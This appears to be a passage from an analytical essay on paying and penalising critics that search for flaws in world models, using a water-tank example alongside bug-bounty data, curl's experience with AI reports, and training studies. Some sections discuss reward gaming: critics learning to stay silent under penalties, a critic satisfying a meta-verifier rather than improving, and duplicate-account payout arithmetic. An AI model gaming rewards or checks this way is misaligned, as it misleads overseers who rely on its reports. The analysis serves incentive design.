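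A payment that rises steadily creates a milder form of this problem. Suppose the payment is 50 this week and 60 next week. A critic that has already found the flaw gains by waiting unless a rival has more than a one in six chance of reporting it first. A single critic faces no such risk, so a rising payment works much better with several independent critics.

Platforms that run contests for finding faults in blockchain programs mostly use a shared prize with a penalty for duplicates. Under Code4rena's *Awarding*, the n finders of a severe flaw equally divide 10 × 0.85ⁿ⁻¹ shares of the prize pool. A sole finder gets 10 shares, and three finders get about 2.4 each, before a bonus for the best report. AgentArena's *Reward Distribution* has a similar rule for competing AI agents, which gives them a good reason to look where others don't. In its example of a $100 pool, an agent that alone finds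 a medium flaw earns $14.29, while six agents that find the same severe flaw earn $3.27 each.

Even with such a penalty, a finder can earn more by reporting a flaw twice. *The Sybilooor's Guide to Audit Competition Math*, by the pseudonymous researcher Drastic Watermelon (2025), shows this for a version of the formula that uses 0.9 instead of 0.85. If two people find a severe flaw, each gets 4.5 shares. If one of them files it again from a second account, the flaw appears to have three finders with 2.7 shares each, and the cheat collects 5.4. A cheat who is the only finder gets 9 shares instead of 10. HackenProof's *CA bounty distribution rules* use the same 0.9 formula and state that multiple accounts don't bring in more money, but by this arithmetic that is true only for sole finders.

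Code4rena's lower factor reduces the gain from posing as two finders but doesn't remove it. When two people find the same flaw, one who poses as two gets 4.8 shares instead of 4.25. AgentArena's penalty is weaker, since a severe flaw starts with a weight of 16 and loses only 1 for each duplicate. In the same situation, an agent that poses as two gets 9.3 instead of 7.5. A designer who runs all the critics can prevent this by counting operators instead of reports.

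A pool also makes it hard for a critic to know v in advance, because the value of a share depends on how many flaws the others find. The pool must still be paid out if nobody finds a serious flaw. Code4rena's *Historical info* says that in many contests before 2025, the main pool then went to satisfactory reports on minor issues. Anyone who expected a program to have no serious flaws therefore had a reason to put effort into reports on minor ones.

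All of these rules give critics an incentive to split one flaw into several. A critic could report an inflow of 14 on Monday and another of 13 on Thursday and claim two payments. CodeHawks, another contest platform, treats issues with the same root cause as duplicates. For the tank, the designer could check whether one correction removes both problems. Raising the bound to 14 does, so the two reports count as one flaw.

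The designer shouldn't define causes too broadly, though. If "the model ignores outlet faults" counts as a single flaw, the first critic to report a blocked outlet gets the whole payment, and no critic has a reason to look for an outlet that sticks open.

### Pricing by severity

Code4rena gives 10 shares for a severe flaw and 3 for a medium one, and AgentArena uses weights of 16 and 8. These tiers are based on W, the flaw's importance to the owner, but the search condition depends on how hard the flaw is to find. In the tank example, a false bound and a blocked outlet both end with water on the floor, so both belong in the top tier, yet the blocked outlet needs fifty times the payment. The owner can partly correct this by paying more for missing effects than for false numbers within the same tier.

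Somebody has to decide which tier a flaw belongs to, and this is awkward when the flaw has not yet caused harm. A higher tier earns the critic more money and costs the owner more, so their interests conflict. In Google's bug bounty, the company's reviewers decide the final amount. According to Code4rena's *Judging criteria*, judges decide validity and severity after considering the client's views, and they receive a share of the prize pool.

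A flaw in a world model raises a further difficulty, because the estimate of harm comes from a text that the critic has just shown to be wrong. The designer can reduce this problem by ranking outcomes before any report arrives, for instance by ranking an overflow as worse than a burnt-out heater. When a critic reports a flaw, the designer corrects the model and computes the worst outcome in the corrected version. By this measure, the blocked outlet is worse than the false bound, since it leaves less time to react. The calculation doesn't show how often outlets block, so someone who neither pays nor receives the money should judge that.

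Critics should also have a reason to work out a flaw's consequences themselves. At Code4rena, a report that identifies a flaw but misses its worst effect may get only 25, 50 or 75 percent of the usual credit. Under a similar rule, a critic that only points to the inflow of 14 would earn less than one that shows how it floods the room.

### What happened when Google raised its prices

The best field evidence on price comes from Google's bug bounty, the Vulnerability Rewards Program. In July 2024 Google raised its main programme's rewards, which had barely changed since 2013. The maximum for a bug that lets an attacker run code on Google's servers rose from $31,337 to $101,010 in the most sensitive applications (Tier 0) and from $31,337 to $75,000 in ordinary ones (Tier 2). For the lowest-priority applications, the range stayed at $1,337 to $5,000.

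*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares the 18 months before the rise in payments with the six months after it, using data on 957 distinct bugs from 487 researchers. It reports the response as an elasticity, the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in the average payment. An elasticity of 1 means that doubling the payment doubles the number of bugs.

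Overall, the response to higher payments was weak. The average payment per bug rose by 177 percent, from $1,507 to $4,175, while the number of bugs rose by 37 percent, from about 35 to 48 a month, an elasticity of 0.2. A stricter test for a jump at the date of the change fell just short of statistical significance. When Wang and colleagues left out bugs in Google's cloud products, the overall rise disappeared.

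Reports of valuable bugs increased much more. Researchers reported about 6 Tier 0 bugs in the 18 months before the rise and about 20 in the six months after it. The elasticity was 7.2, although with so few bugs the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2.2 to 32.4. For bugs that Google's reviewers marked as exceptionally well reported, the elasticity was 2.2, with an interval from 0.7 to 9. Both increases remained after excluding the cloud bugs.

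Some of this effort seems to have come from Tier 2. Its share of all bugs fell by about half, which works out to a drop from roughly 10 bugs a month to 7, even though its maximum payments also more than doubled. Researchers apparently respond to how much a tier pays relative to the others, so raising payments in one tier can reduce the search for flaws in another.

Researchers who already knew the programme found more Tier 0 bugs than before. Google didn't attract an unusual number of new researchers, but a few of those who came were very productive. Some of these may have left other companies' programmes, in which case part of Google's gain was a loss to those programmes.

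This was a before-and-after comparison, not an experiment. Two Google programmes whose posted rewards stayed the same showed no clear change in the number of bugs, which supports the conclusion. Wang and colleagues also know of no major competitor that changed its prices at the time. Their main study period ends in December 2024 because AI bug-hunting tools spread in 2025. Tier 0 reports seemed to decline later in 2025, possibly because researchers had already found the easier bugs.

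### Why a fixed price buys less over time

A decline of this kind is normal. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a platform that hosts bug bounties for other organisations. After the initial rush, the rate of discovery fell roughly as 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. At that rate, a programme receives about 40 percent as many valid reports in its tenth week as in its first, and about 20 percent as many after a year.

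Rewards rose as bugs became harder to find, but not enough to keep a researcher's expected payoff from falling. Maillart and colleagues estimated that the expected payoff from the tenth bug in a programme was only about a third of the payoff from the first. A researcher who moved between programmes didn't face this decline. In their simplest model, each new programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme. The oldest programmes lost fewer reports than younger ones, though the team had expected them to lose the most. The team had no data on how much effort a search takes, so they couldn't tell how much of the slowdown came from harder bugs and how much from poor pay.

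Under the search condition, a fixed payment eventually becomes too low to justify another search, because each failed search makes it less likely that there is a flaw to find. For the tank's false bound, the minimum payment is 10 for the first search, 18 after one failure, 34 after two and 66 after three. If the payment is fixed at 50, critics that know of the earlier failures stop after the third failure, when there is still a 3 percent chance that the bound is false.

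Maillart and colleagues recommend recruiting new researchers instead of trying harder to keep successful ones. No single researcher found most of the bugs in a programme, and the total number of bugs found grew slightly faster than the number of researchers. They also suggest drawing attention to major updates, since new code has new bugs. An owner who replaces the tank's outlet could likewise raise the payment for flaws in the lines of the model that describe the new outlet.

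### When the critic is an AI system

Most of the cost of an AI critic's search is computation, which its operator can measure precisely. An owner who runs the critics can also order a thousand valve searches at a cost of 5 each without offering any prize. Prices still matter if the critic decides how to divide its budget.

When a critic has a limited budget and many plants to check, a payment above the minimum may not be enough to make it search the valves. At a flat payment of 50 for each confirmed flaw, the critic earns 5 per unit of computation from searching logs and 0.1 from searching valves. Raising the valve payment to 600 makes the valve search profitable, but the critic still earns only 1.2 per unit from it. The critic would keep reading logs until the valve payment exceeded 2,500.

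A human bounty hunter can read a price list and decide to learn about valves, but training changes a critic only after it receives a reward. A large reward for valve flaws therefore has no effect until the critic happens to find such a flaw. With the tank's numbers, a critic needs about 10 searches on average to earn its first reward if it searches logs, but about 100 if it searches valves. Each successful log search makes further log searches more likely, so the critic may almost stop searching valves before it earns any reward for them. Nobody seems to have measured this for critics of world models, but it follows from how such training works.

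The designer can counter this by reserving a fixed share of searches for missing effects, or by lowering the reward for a kind of flaw each time a critic reports another example. The designer can also run the solver and the log script before the critics start and reward only flaws these tools missed, so critics aren't rewarded for the easiest finds. Planting flaws of a rare kind can make them common enough for critics to learn from.

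Copies of one model also change the calculation for rivals, which assumed that the four critics search independently. If the copies are so similar that all four find the false bound or all four miss it, the chance of finding it stays at 0.5. Each critic's chance of winning the prize falls to 0.025, so the payment must exceed 40. The owner then pays for four searches and learns no more than from one. Critics built on different models would probably be better value, much as newcomers are in a bug bounty.

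### Flaws that are still not worth looking for

Some flaws cost more to find than they are worth to the owner, such as one that takes a month of simulation to expose and would waste only a little water. Leaving these undiscovered is reasonable. Rare flaws are more worrying. If only one plant in 500 has a given flaw in its model, and the search is as hard as the one for the valve, the payment must exceed 50,000. An owner with a single tank won't offer that, but a manufacturer with thousands of tanks might.

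A flaw that is hard to demonstrate needs a higher payment too, because the critic can be right and earn nothing. The week-long test in the tank's written rule would miss a rare blockage more than nine times in ten. If the test is the only way to confirm the report, the minimum payment rises from 500 to more than 5,000. The owner could instead pay part of the money for a well-argued proposal, whatever the test shows, but critics would then have a reason to submit plausible proposals they don't believe.

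Flaws outside the listed tiers earn nothing, however serious they are. If the owner has ranked only overflows and heater damage, no critic has a reason to check whether the outlet sprays hot water where the technician stands. The designer can add a tier for all other flaws and let the judge set the amount. Critics can't work out in advance whether looking for unlisted flaws would be worth the effort, so this tier would mostly bring in flaws found while looking for something else.

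## Penalising false alarms

A payment high enough to make the valve search worthwhile also makes it worthwhile to file reports that are probably wrong. If a critic earns 50 when it is right and loses nothing when it is wrong, it should report every suspicion, and the owner has to check them all. A fine for false alarms discourages this, but even a small fine can also suppress reports the owner would have wanted to read.

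### What happened to curl

Most bug-bounty reports were invalid long before AI systems wrote any of them. *Devising Effective Policies for Bug-Bounty Platforms and Security Vulnerability Discovery* (Zhao, Laszka and Grossklags, 2017) reports that less than a quarter of submissions to the major platforms were valid. If each check costs the owner 20, the owner spends more than 80 on checking for every valid report.

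The effort of writing a report used to limit the number of reports filed. If a report costs 5 to write and a correct one pays 50, filing it makes sense only if it has more than a 10 percent chance of being right. If a language model writes it for 0.05, that threshold falls to 0.1 percent, so far more bad reports are worth filing under the same bounty rules.

The maintainers of curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet, had this problem throughout 2025. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, first tried milder remedies, according to the Linux news site LWN. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. At the end of January 2026, the project stopped paying for reports.

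By late February the bad reports had mostly stopped, Stenberg says in *curl security moves again* (2026), but he wonders whether a simultaneous change of reporting platform was partly responsible. In March the project returned to its old platform, HackerOne, still without offering a bounty. By April, he writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, nearly all of them written with AI, and most were very good. About 15 or 16 percent described a confirmed vulnerability, equal to or slightly above the 2024 rate, and many more than before described an ordinary bug. Ending the bounty may have driven the careless reporters away, or they may have got better tools.

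Good reports are a burden too, and fines for false alarms can't relieve it. In a May post that Willison (2026) quotes, Stenberg counted more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and said he was working more than ever. The Internet Bug Bounty, a donation-funded pool that paid for reports on open-source software, stopped taking submissions at the end of March. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* quotes HackerOne's explanation that the balance between finding flaws and being able to fix them had shifted. The pause also ended rewards at Node.js, a widely used platform for running web servers (Node.js, *discontinuing security bug bounties*).

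Other paid programmes did complain of bad reports. At Bugcrowd, a large bounty platform, submissions more than quadrupled within three weeks in March, and most were false or of low quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Google stopped accepting product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty on 1 October. ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* (2026) quotes Google's statement that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were not valid. But roughly 85 percent of curl's reports in that good spring weren't confirmed vulnerabilities either, so a low share of valid reports doesn't show whether the rest were junk or useful by-products.

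If the designer counts by-products such as ordinary bugs as false alarms, a useful critic can lose more reward than it earns. In November 2026 Anthropic's OSS Scanner, an AI service that searches open-source code, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed 5 of them and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs. The last had the issue backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

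Suppose the scanner had gained 50 for each confirmed vulnerability and lost 10 for each false alarm. Its total would have been 210 if only the last four reports counted as false alarms, and −150 if the 36 bugs did too. The project had also recently raised its requirements for the lowest severity level, so some of those bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier. It seems better to penalise critics only for wrong claims, and to give neither a reward nor a penalty for real but minor problems.

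### The reporting rule

Let p be the critic's confidence that its report is right, v the payment for a confirmed flaw and L the fine for a false alarm. If the critic reports, it earns v with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p. If it stays silent, it gets nothing. Reporting is therefore worthwhile only if

pv − (1 − p)L > 0, which is the same as p > L/(v + L).

With a payment of 50, a fine of 10 sets the bar at 17 percent and a fine of 50 sets it at 50 percent. The bar depends on the ratio of the fine to the payment, so a single fine sets a higher bar for flaws with smaller payments.

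| Fine | Bar at a payment of 50 | Bar at a payment of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 17% | 2% |
| 50 | 50% | 9% |

To choose the fine, the owner needs to know which reports are worth reading. If checking a report costs k, and learning of the flaw is worth W, a report is worth reading when pW > k. With a checking cost of 20 and a flaw worth 1,000, that means any report with a confidence above 2 percent. (Counting the payment of 50 as a cost to the owner moves this only to 2.1 percent.) The critic applies the same bar as the owner if L/(v + L) = k/W, which gives

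L = vk/(W − k).

For a payment of 50, the right fine is about 1. For a payment of 500, it is about 10.

These fines are much smaller than one would expect. With a payment of 50, a fine of 10 makes critics withhold every report in which their confidence is between 2 and 17 percent, though an owner who has just read four useless reports may find that fine lenient. A hundred reports with a confidence of 10 percent would cost the owner 2,000 to check and would contain about ten real flaws, worth 10,000 in total.

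The calculation assumes that the owner can always pay for another check. If the technician has time for ten reports a week and thirty worthwhile ones arrive, checking one means leaving another unchecked, and the confidence needed to submit a report should rise until only the best ten come in. If the tenth best has a confidence of 15 percent, the fine should be about 9. The right fine for a project as overloaded as curl might therefore be well above the one calculated from the cost of a single check.

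The rule also assumes that the critic's confidence is accurate. Stenberg complained that the OSS Scanner was far too quick to call its findings vulnerabilities. A critic that gives its reports a 50 percent chance of being right, when the true figure is 1 percent, will keep filing at a fine of 10 and keep losing money until its operator notices.

### A fine can stop the search first

Fines also reduce what a critic can expect to earn from a search. The valve search, for example, costs 5 and finds a real fault one time in a hundred, so at a payment of 600 it earns 6 on average, a surplus of 1. If another four searches in a hundred produce a convincing argument for a fault that doesn't exist, one in five of the critic's reports is right.

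A fine of 25 sets the reporting bar at only 4 percent, so a critic that has already made such an argument will file it. But the fines average 0.04 × 25 = 1 per search, which uses up the whole surplus. At any higher fine, the operator stops searching for valve faults. The owner sees no sign of this, because no one withholds a report. Fewer reports about valves arrive, while reports about log entries, which are rarely wrong, continue.

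Payments for hard flaws have to rise to offset the fines. In this example, each unit of fine adds 4 to the minimum payment, so a fine of 12 raises it from 500 to 548. Introducing fines without raising these payments reduces what a critic can expect to earn by searching for hard flaws.

### Negative rewards in training

For a critic in training, the fine is a negative reward, and the bar calculated above may not hold. A common training method has the critic attempt the same task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. Suppose a critic examines the tank's model eight times and never finds the valve fault. In five attempts it raises a false alarm and scores −L, and in the other three it reports nothing and scores 0. The three silent attempts score above the average, so training reinforces silence.

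Many versions of this method also divide the scores by their spread within the group. Then a penalty of 1 discourages the five false alarms as strongly as a penalty of 50, because changing the penalty scales the scores and their spread by the same factor. The size of the penalty matters only in groups where at least one attempt finds a real flaw, and such groups are rare for the valve. With the rates above, a critic receives its first penalty after about 25 searches on average and its first reward after about 100. By then it may have learned to say nothing about valves.

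*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes an inaction trap, in which a model penalized for errors learns to attempt nothing because that is the easiest way to avoid them. Li and Shi trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems in Lean under five reward schemes, with three runs of each. When the scheme only penalized proof steps that produced errors, success fell to essentially zero in all three runs. Under the three schemes without a penalty, the model kept learning in every run. The fifth scheme combined the penalty with credit for good steps. Two of its runs collapsed and the third reached full success, so adding a positive reward doesn't reliably prevent the trap.

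Their remedy is to keep the reward for success as the main signal, pair every penalty with a reward for the correct action, and begin with a few scripted demonstrations of that action. On simulated customer-service and system-administration tasks, this brought rule violations close to zero while the models still completed the tasks. For a tank critic, the designer could penalize citing a log entry without checking it against the level readings, give a small reward for checking, and include some worked reports of valve faults among the demonstrations. It would also make sense to train without penalties until the critic regularly finds hard flaws. Neither idea seems to have been tried on critics of world models.

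### Deposits

A deposit is a fine that the critic pays in advance. The critic puts down a sum with each report and gets it back if the adjudicator confirms the flaw. It loses the same amount in the same cases as under a fine, so the reporting rule is unchanged. With a deposit of 1 and a payment of 50, the critic gains on average from reporting a flaw if the chance of confirmation is above about 2 percent.

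A deposit is easier to enforce than a fine, because an operator who owes fines can abandon the account, as the people Stenberg banned did. A deposit also works when the designer doesn't know who the operator is. But it ties up money while the adjudicator decides, which takes much longer for a week-long valve test than for a log entry. An operator with little capital would then favour reports that can be checked against a log entry. To reduce this effect, the designer could return the deposit as soon as a report passes a basic check of its evidence.

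The owner shouldn't keep forfeited deposits, because doing so would let them profit from every rejection. This is especially worrying for specifications, where the owner also decides whether an outcome is acceptable. Putting the money into the prize fund avoids this conflict of interest without changing the critics' incentives much.

### Track records and quotas

A designer can also limit who may report and how often. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg says he wants a reporting system with features including bans, rate limits and a minimum account age. He expects to rely more over time on reporters' reputations, including how they have behaved towards other projects. Node.js has introduced a reputation requirement based on HackerOne's Signal score.

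A quota works without any estimate of the right fine. If a critic may file only ten reports a week, each weak report takes the place of a better one, so the critic ranks its findings and drops the worst. But it ranks them by expected payment, which may not match the owner's priorities. With a flat payment of 50, the critic puts a trivial log entry it is certain about ahead of a serious valve fault it is only 10 percent confident in. Quotas, like prizes, should apply to each operator, not to each copy of a critic the operator runs.

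Reputation requirements are hard on newcomers, who have no record yet. In the bug-bounty data of Maillart and colleagues, newcomers account for many of the new finds. The requirements also favour critics with an easy specialty. A critic that reports only contradictions will have a nearly perfect record, while one that looks for missing effects will often be wrong. Keeping separate records for each kind of flaw would be fairer. The designer can also test a newcomer on planted flaws before anyone reads its other reports.

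DARPA, the US defence research agency, built a track record into the scoring of its AI Cyber Challenge, whose final took place in 2025. The finalists' systems searched open-source programs for vulnerabilities and repaired them without human help. The organizers multiplied a team's points by an accuracy multiplier,

1 − (1 − r)⁴,

where r is the share of the team's submissions that were accurate. Take a team with ten accurate submissions worth 2 points each and ten inaccurate ones. Its r is 0.5, the multiplier is 0.9375, and its 20 points become 18.75.

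Another inaccurate submission would reduce this score to about 18.49, and another accurate one would raise it to about 20.87. Submitting is therefore worthwhile if the chance of being right is above roughly 0.26/(0.26 + 2.12), or 11 percent. A team that has made no mistakes risks far less. If it has ten accurate submissions, its first mistake lowers its score by about a thousandth of a point.

The penalty is also weak for a team that has already made many mistakes. If nine in ten of its submissions are wrong, a new one is worth making with only about a 5 percent chance of being right, because the team has already lost most of its points. The formula therefore mainly deters teams with middling accuracy, and even for them this threshold never rises much above 11 percent when all submissions have the same value. That is probably reasonable where software can test most submissions, but it would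 be too lenient where each one takes a technician half a day.

### A second model that checks the critique

Instead of fining critics after a person has read the report, the designer can have another model judge whether the alleged flaw exists. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a critic of mathematical proofs this way. The critic reads a proof written in ordinary mathematical language, lists the problems it finds and gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or gaps, or 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. (The paper calls the critic a verifier.)

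At first they rewarded it only for the right format and for agreeing with an expert's score. If s′ is the critic's score and s the expert's, the second part is R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|. A critic could therefore give a bad proof the right score, invent its reasons and still receive the full reward. Shao and colleagues then had experts grade the critic's analyses and used those grades to train a second model, the meta-verifier. It judges whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score. The new reward is

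R = R_format × R_score × R_meta,

where R_meta is the second model's rating of the analysis. Suppose a proof deserves 0 and the critic gives it 0, but for invented reasons. It used to earn 1, and if the second model gives the analysis 0, it now earns nothing. A critic that gives the proof 0.5 and backs this with an analysis rated 0.5 earns 0.25.

The average quality of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before. But the quality ratings came from the meta-verifier, which the critic had just been trained to satisfy. Some of the increase may reflect better critiques, and some may reflect the critic learning what the meta-verifier accepts. Expert ratings from before and after the training would have distinguished these effects.

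The critic in this design can't just stay silent, because it has to score every proof and earns a full reward for correctly passing a good one. Training it this way requires texts of known quality. Nobody has an expert's score for the tank's world model, so the designer could use this method only on models with known flaws.

Shao and colleagues later automated the labelling of new proofs. They generated many critiques of each proof and ran the meta-verifier several times to vote on each critique that reported a problem. If enough critiques with the lowest score survived the vote, the proof received that score. If no critique survived, the proof was labelled correct. Unclear cases went to experts or were dropped. Shao and colleagues argue that this works because confirming a reported problem is easier than finding one. That is true of a false step in a proof and of the tank's contradictory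 assumption, but confirming a blocked outlet takes more work than finding it.

### When a few false alarms spoil the training

In the cases so far, the owner has had to spend time checking each false alarm. A false alarm does more damage if nobody checks it and the critic's verdicts directly train the author. Li and Shi tested a version of this with a small model (1.7 billion parameters) on customer-service tasks with rules of procedure. In one condition, a fixed program detected rule violations and penalized them. In the other, a copy of the model criticized the model's behaviour, and each violation it reported led to the same penalty.

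The self-critic caught every violation, and 94 percent of its accusations were correct. Even so, it failed as a reward. The models trained on it committed about 0.94 violations per task and completed no tasks, compared with 0.38 violations and a success rate of 0.33 for those trained on the fixed rule. A frozen copy of the critic, which didn't change during training, did equally badly. Li and Shi conclude that the false alarms were to blame and put them at about 6 percent. (This is the share of accusations that were wrong, which is different from the share of innocent actions that the critic accused.)

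The comparison rests on three runs per condition. The fixed rule's mean success rate of 0.33, with a reported spread of 0.47, is what one complete success and two complete failures would give, so there is little evidence that it worked reliably either. It did reduce violations, and the result agrees with a second test on airline bookings. In that test, a self-critic predicted failed tasks much better than a set of written rules did, but using it as a training reward brought the model's score down to zero. Training on the rules or on the final outcome raised the score.

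In *OS-Themis*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view about judging whether an AI system has completed a task on a phone or computer. They argue that once a judge recognizes most successes, letting it miss a few more is worthwhile if it then passes fewer failures, because training reinforces whatever passes. Their system includes a reviewer that challenges the evidence before the final verdict and must base each objection on something visible in the record.

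An owner who reads the reports should therefore welcome one even if the critic is only 2 percent confident in it, but a critic whose verdicts go straight into training should be far more certain. A single penalty for false alarms can't suit both uses. It would be better to keep the penalty light, let the adjudicator sort the reports, and train the author only on confirmed flaws.

The more serious the flaws, the riskier it is to let a second model discard reports. Suppose a hundred reports arrive, five of them correct, and a cheap model passes 90 percent of the correct ones and 20 percent of the wrong ones. The owner reads about 24 reports instead of 100 and saves roughly 1,530 in reading costs, but misses half a real flaw on average. The filter is worth using if each flaw is worth 1,000. If a flaw is worth more than about 3,060, the owner does better to read every report and use the model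 only to decide which to read first.

### Uncertain reports of grave flaws

Penalties may deter a critic from reporting weak evidence of a very serious flaw. The formula for the right fine partly prevents this, because the fine is lower for more serious flaws. If finding a flaw is worth 100,000 to the owner and checking still costs 20, a report with a confidence of 0.02 percent is worth reading, and at a payment of 50 the fine should be about 0.01. But critics would then describe every flaw as grave. According to LWN, Stenberg complains that every report arrives labelled critical. The owner therefore has to choose the fine using their own ranking of outcomes, made before any reports come in.

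A critic can state its confidence s with each report instead of making an all-or-nothing choice. It earns v(2s − s²) if the flaw is confirmed and pays vs² if it isn't. If its true confidence is p, its average income is v(2sp − s²), which is highest when s equals p, so the critic earns most by reporting honestly. With v at 50, a critic that states 5 percent earns about 4.9 if the flaw is confirmed and loses about 0.13 if it isn't. Even an honest report of a very slight suspicion has a positive average income, so the designer would need a small filing fee to deter the weakest reports. A fee of 0.02 restores the 2 percent threshold. Bets against a probabilistic world model penalize false alarms automatically in much the same way.

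This encourages the critic to report a suspicion it already has, but gives it too little reward for searching. If the critic reports a valve fault at 5 percent probability and the fault is confirmed, it receives a reward of only 4.9, but the search needed at least 500 to be worthwhile.

Another reply is to accept warnings separately, with neither reward nor penalty. curl has accepted only unpaid reports since February 2026 and receives more than ever, so money isn't always necessary. But people who report to curl may want public credit. Nextcloud, a maker of file-sharing software, still offers credit after suspending payments, according to heise's *Due to AI*. A critic in training doesn't benefit from credit, and if a warning and silence both score 0, training gives it no reason to write the warning. The designer would have to request warnings explicitly, or reward them later if the flaw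 turns out to be real.

The designer can also penalise only careless reports, meaning those that fail a check the critic could easily have made. Quoting a log line that doesn't exist or submitting a proof that the proof checker rejects is careless. A well-argued report of a blocked outlet isn't careless, even if the spare valve makes it a false alarm. This fits Li and Shi's advice to penalise specific actions that a program can detect. Nextcloud similarly treats reports as spam unless the reporter has verified them by hand and added screenshots.

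For the tank, this last approach seems the most suitable. The owner could deduct 1 for a report whose evidence fails the basic check and nothing for one that passes but that an experiment fails to confirm. Careful arguments for faults that the critic doesn't believe in would still pass the check. A weekly quota on proposed experiments would limit how many of these the owner has to test, but it would sometimes exclude the experiment on the valve that does block.

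## Letting critics bet against a probabilistic world model

One log entry can refute a hard limit on inflow but not a probability. If the model assigns a 1 percent daily chance to inflow above 10, it predicts such an entry about once every hundred days. If the owner paid 50 for each entry, critics would earn money even when the model was correct. If the owner paid nothing, critics would have no reason to check whether the true chance is 5 percent. The owner can instead let critics bet on high inflow at the model's odds, so that they tend to profit only if high inflows are more frequent than the model predicts.

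### Staking capital at the model's odds

Shafer (2019), in *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication*, treats a probability distribution as a list of betting offers. Whoever proposes the distribution must sell any payoff for its expected value. A challenger who multiplies the money they risk by a large factor has evidence against the distribution, and a larger factor is stronger evidence. Shafer suggests that a factor of 5 might merit attention and that 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive.

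For the tank, the critic starts with a capital of 1 and each day divides all of it between two outcomes, inflow above 10 and ordinary inflow. Let P(y) be the probability that the model gives to outcome y, and Q(y) the critic's. The day's outcome multiplies the capital by Q(y)/P(y). If the critic puts the chance of high inflow at 5 percent, a day with high inflow multiplies its capital by 0.05/0.01 = 5, and an ordinary day multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. After 100 days with five high inflows, the capital is

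5⁵ × (0.95/0.99)⁹⁵ ≈ 62.

With only one high inflow in 100 days, it falls to about 0.08.

Statisticians call the final capital an e-value, a term for any nonnegative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true.

If the model is right, outcome y occurs with probability P(y), so the expected factor by which each bet multiplies the critic's capital is the sum of P(y) × Q(y)/P(y) over all outcomes. This equals the sum of Q(y), which is 1. The critic's expected capital therefore stays at 1, however many days it bets.

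Suppose the critic stops betting as soon as its capital reaches 1/α. The expected capital is still 1 on every date. Since capital is never negative, its expected value is at least 1/α times the chance that the critic has reached the target. That chance is therefore at most α, however long the betting continues. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, trace this result to Ville's work of 1939. With α at 0.05, a critic betting against a correct model has at most a 5 percent chance of growing its capital from 1 to 20.

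Many standard tests lose their guarantee if someone checks the data repeatedly and stops when the result looks good. Ramdas and colleagues cite a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56 percent admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding to collect more data. A critic in training could easily learn the same habit, but a test based on betting keeps its guarantee no matter when the critic stops.

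However, the guarantee covers only a single stake. If 20 critics each start with 1 and bet separately against a correct model, the chance that at least one reaches 20 can be as high as 64 percent, and their operator might report only that one. The designer should therefore register every stake in advance and look at the average capital, because the same limit applies to it. The 20 critics would need 400 in total to bring their average to 20.

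### How long a flaw takes to show

Because daily factors multiply, their logarithms add up, and the average logarithm determines how fast the capital grows over time. If the critic's probabilities are right, the expected growth per day is

Σ Q(y) ln(Q(y)/P(y)).

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For the tank it is 0.05 × ln 5 + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.99), or about 0.041. A twentyfold gain requires the logarithm to grow by ln 20, or about 3, which takes about 73 days at this rate.

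A critic that understands the cause of the high inflows can win sooner. Suppose it rains one day in four, and inflow exceeds 10 on a fifth of rainy days and never on dry ones. The overall chance is still 5 percent. A critic that bets only on rainy days, giving high inflow a 20 percent chance, needs about seven rainy days, or about 28 days in all, for a twentyfold gain. So betting can reward a critic for finding a variable that the model lacks, as long as it helps predict something the model forecasts.

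Rare events take far longer. Suppose the author adds the blocked outlet to the model with a chance of 1 in 100,000 a day, but the true chance is 1 in 10,000. The expected growth is now about 0.00014 a day, and a twentyfold gain takes about 58 years. One blockage multiplies the critic's capital by at most 10, so the critic has to wait for at least two. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) describes a similar problem in robot testing, where ordinary sampling is inefficient if extreme outcomes are very rare.

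More frequent observations expose errors sooner. A manufacturer with a thousand independent tanks could expose the same error in about three weeks. The method also suits the ε in Dalrymple and colleagues' formula, which limits the chance that the model is wrong in any one step. With one-minute steps, an ε of 1 in 10,000 and a true rate of 1 in 1,000, a critic would need only about 36 hours. The owner of a single tank with a slightly unreliable valve can't speed up detection in these ways.

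### Paying for a better forecast

The critic's income shouldn't simply be its final capital. A critic that maximizes its average income and believes high inflow has a 5 percent chance would stake everything on high inflow every day. At the model's odds, this returns 100 times the stake with a 5 percent chance, or 5 times the stake on average, while dividing the stake as above returns an average of only 1.16 times. But the first ordinary day would wipe out the critic's capital, and with it the evidence against the model. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and avoid it by maximizing the expected logarithm of the capital.

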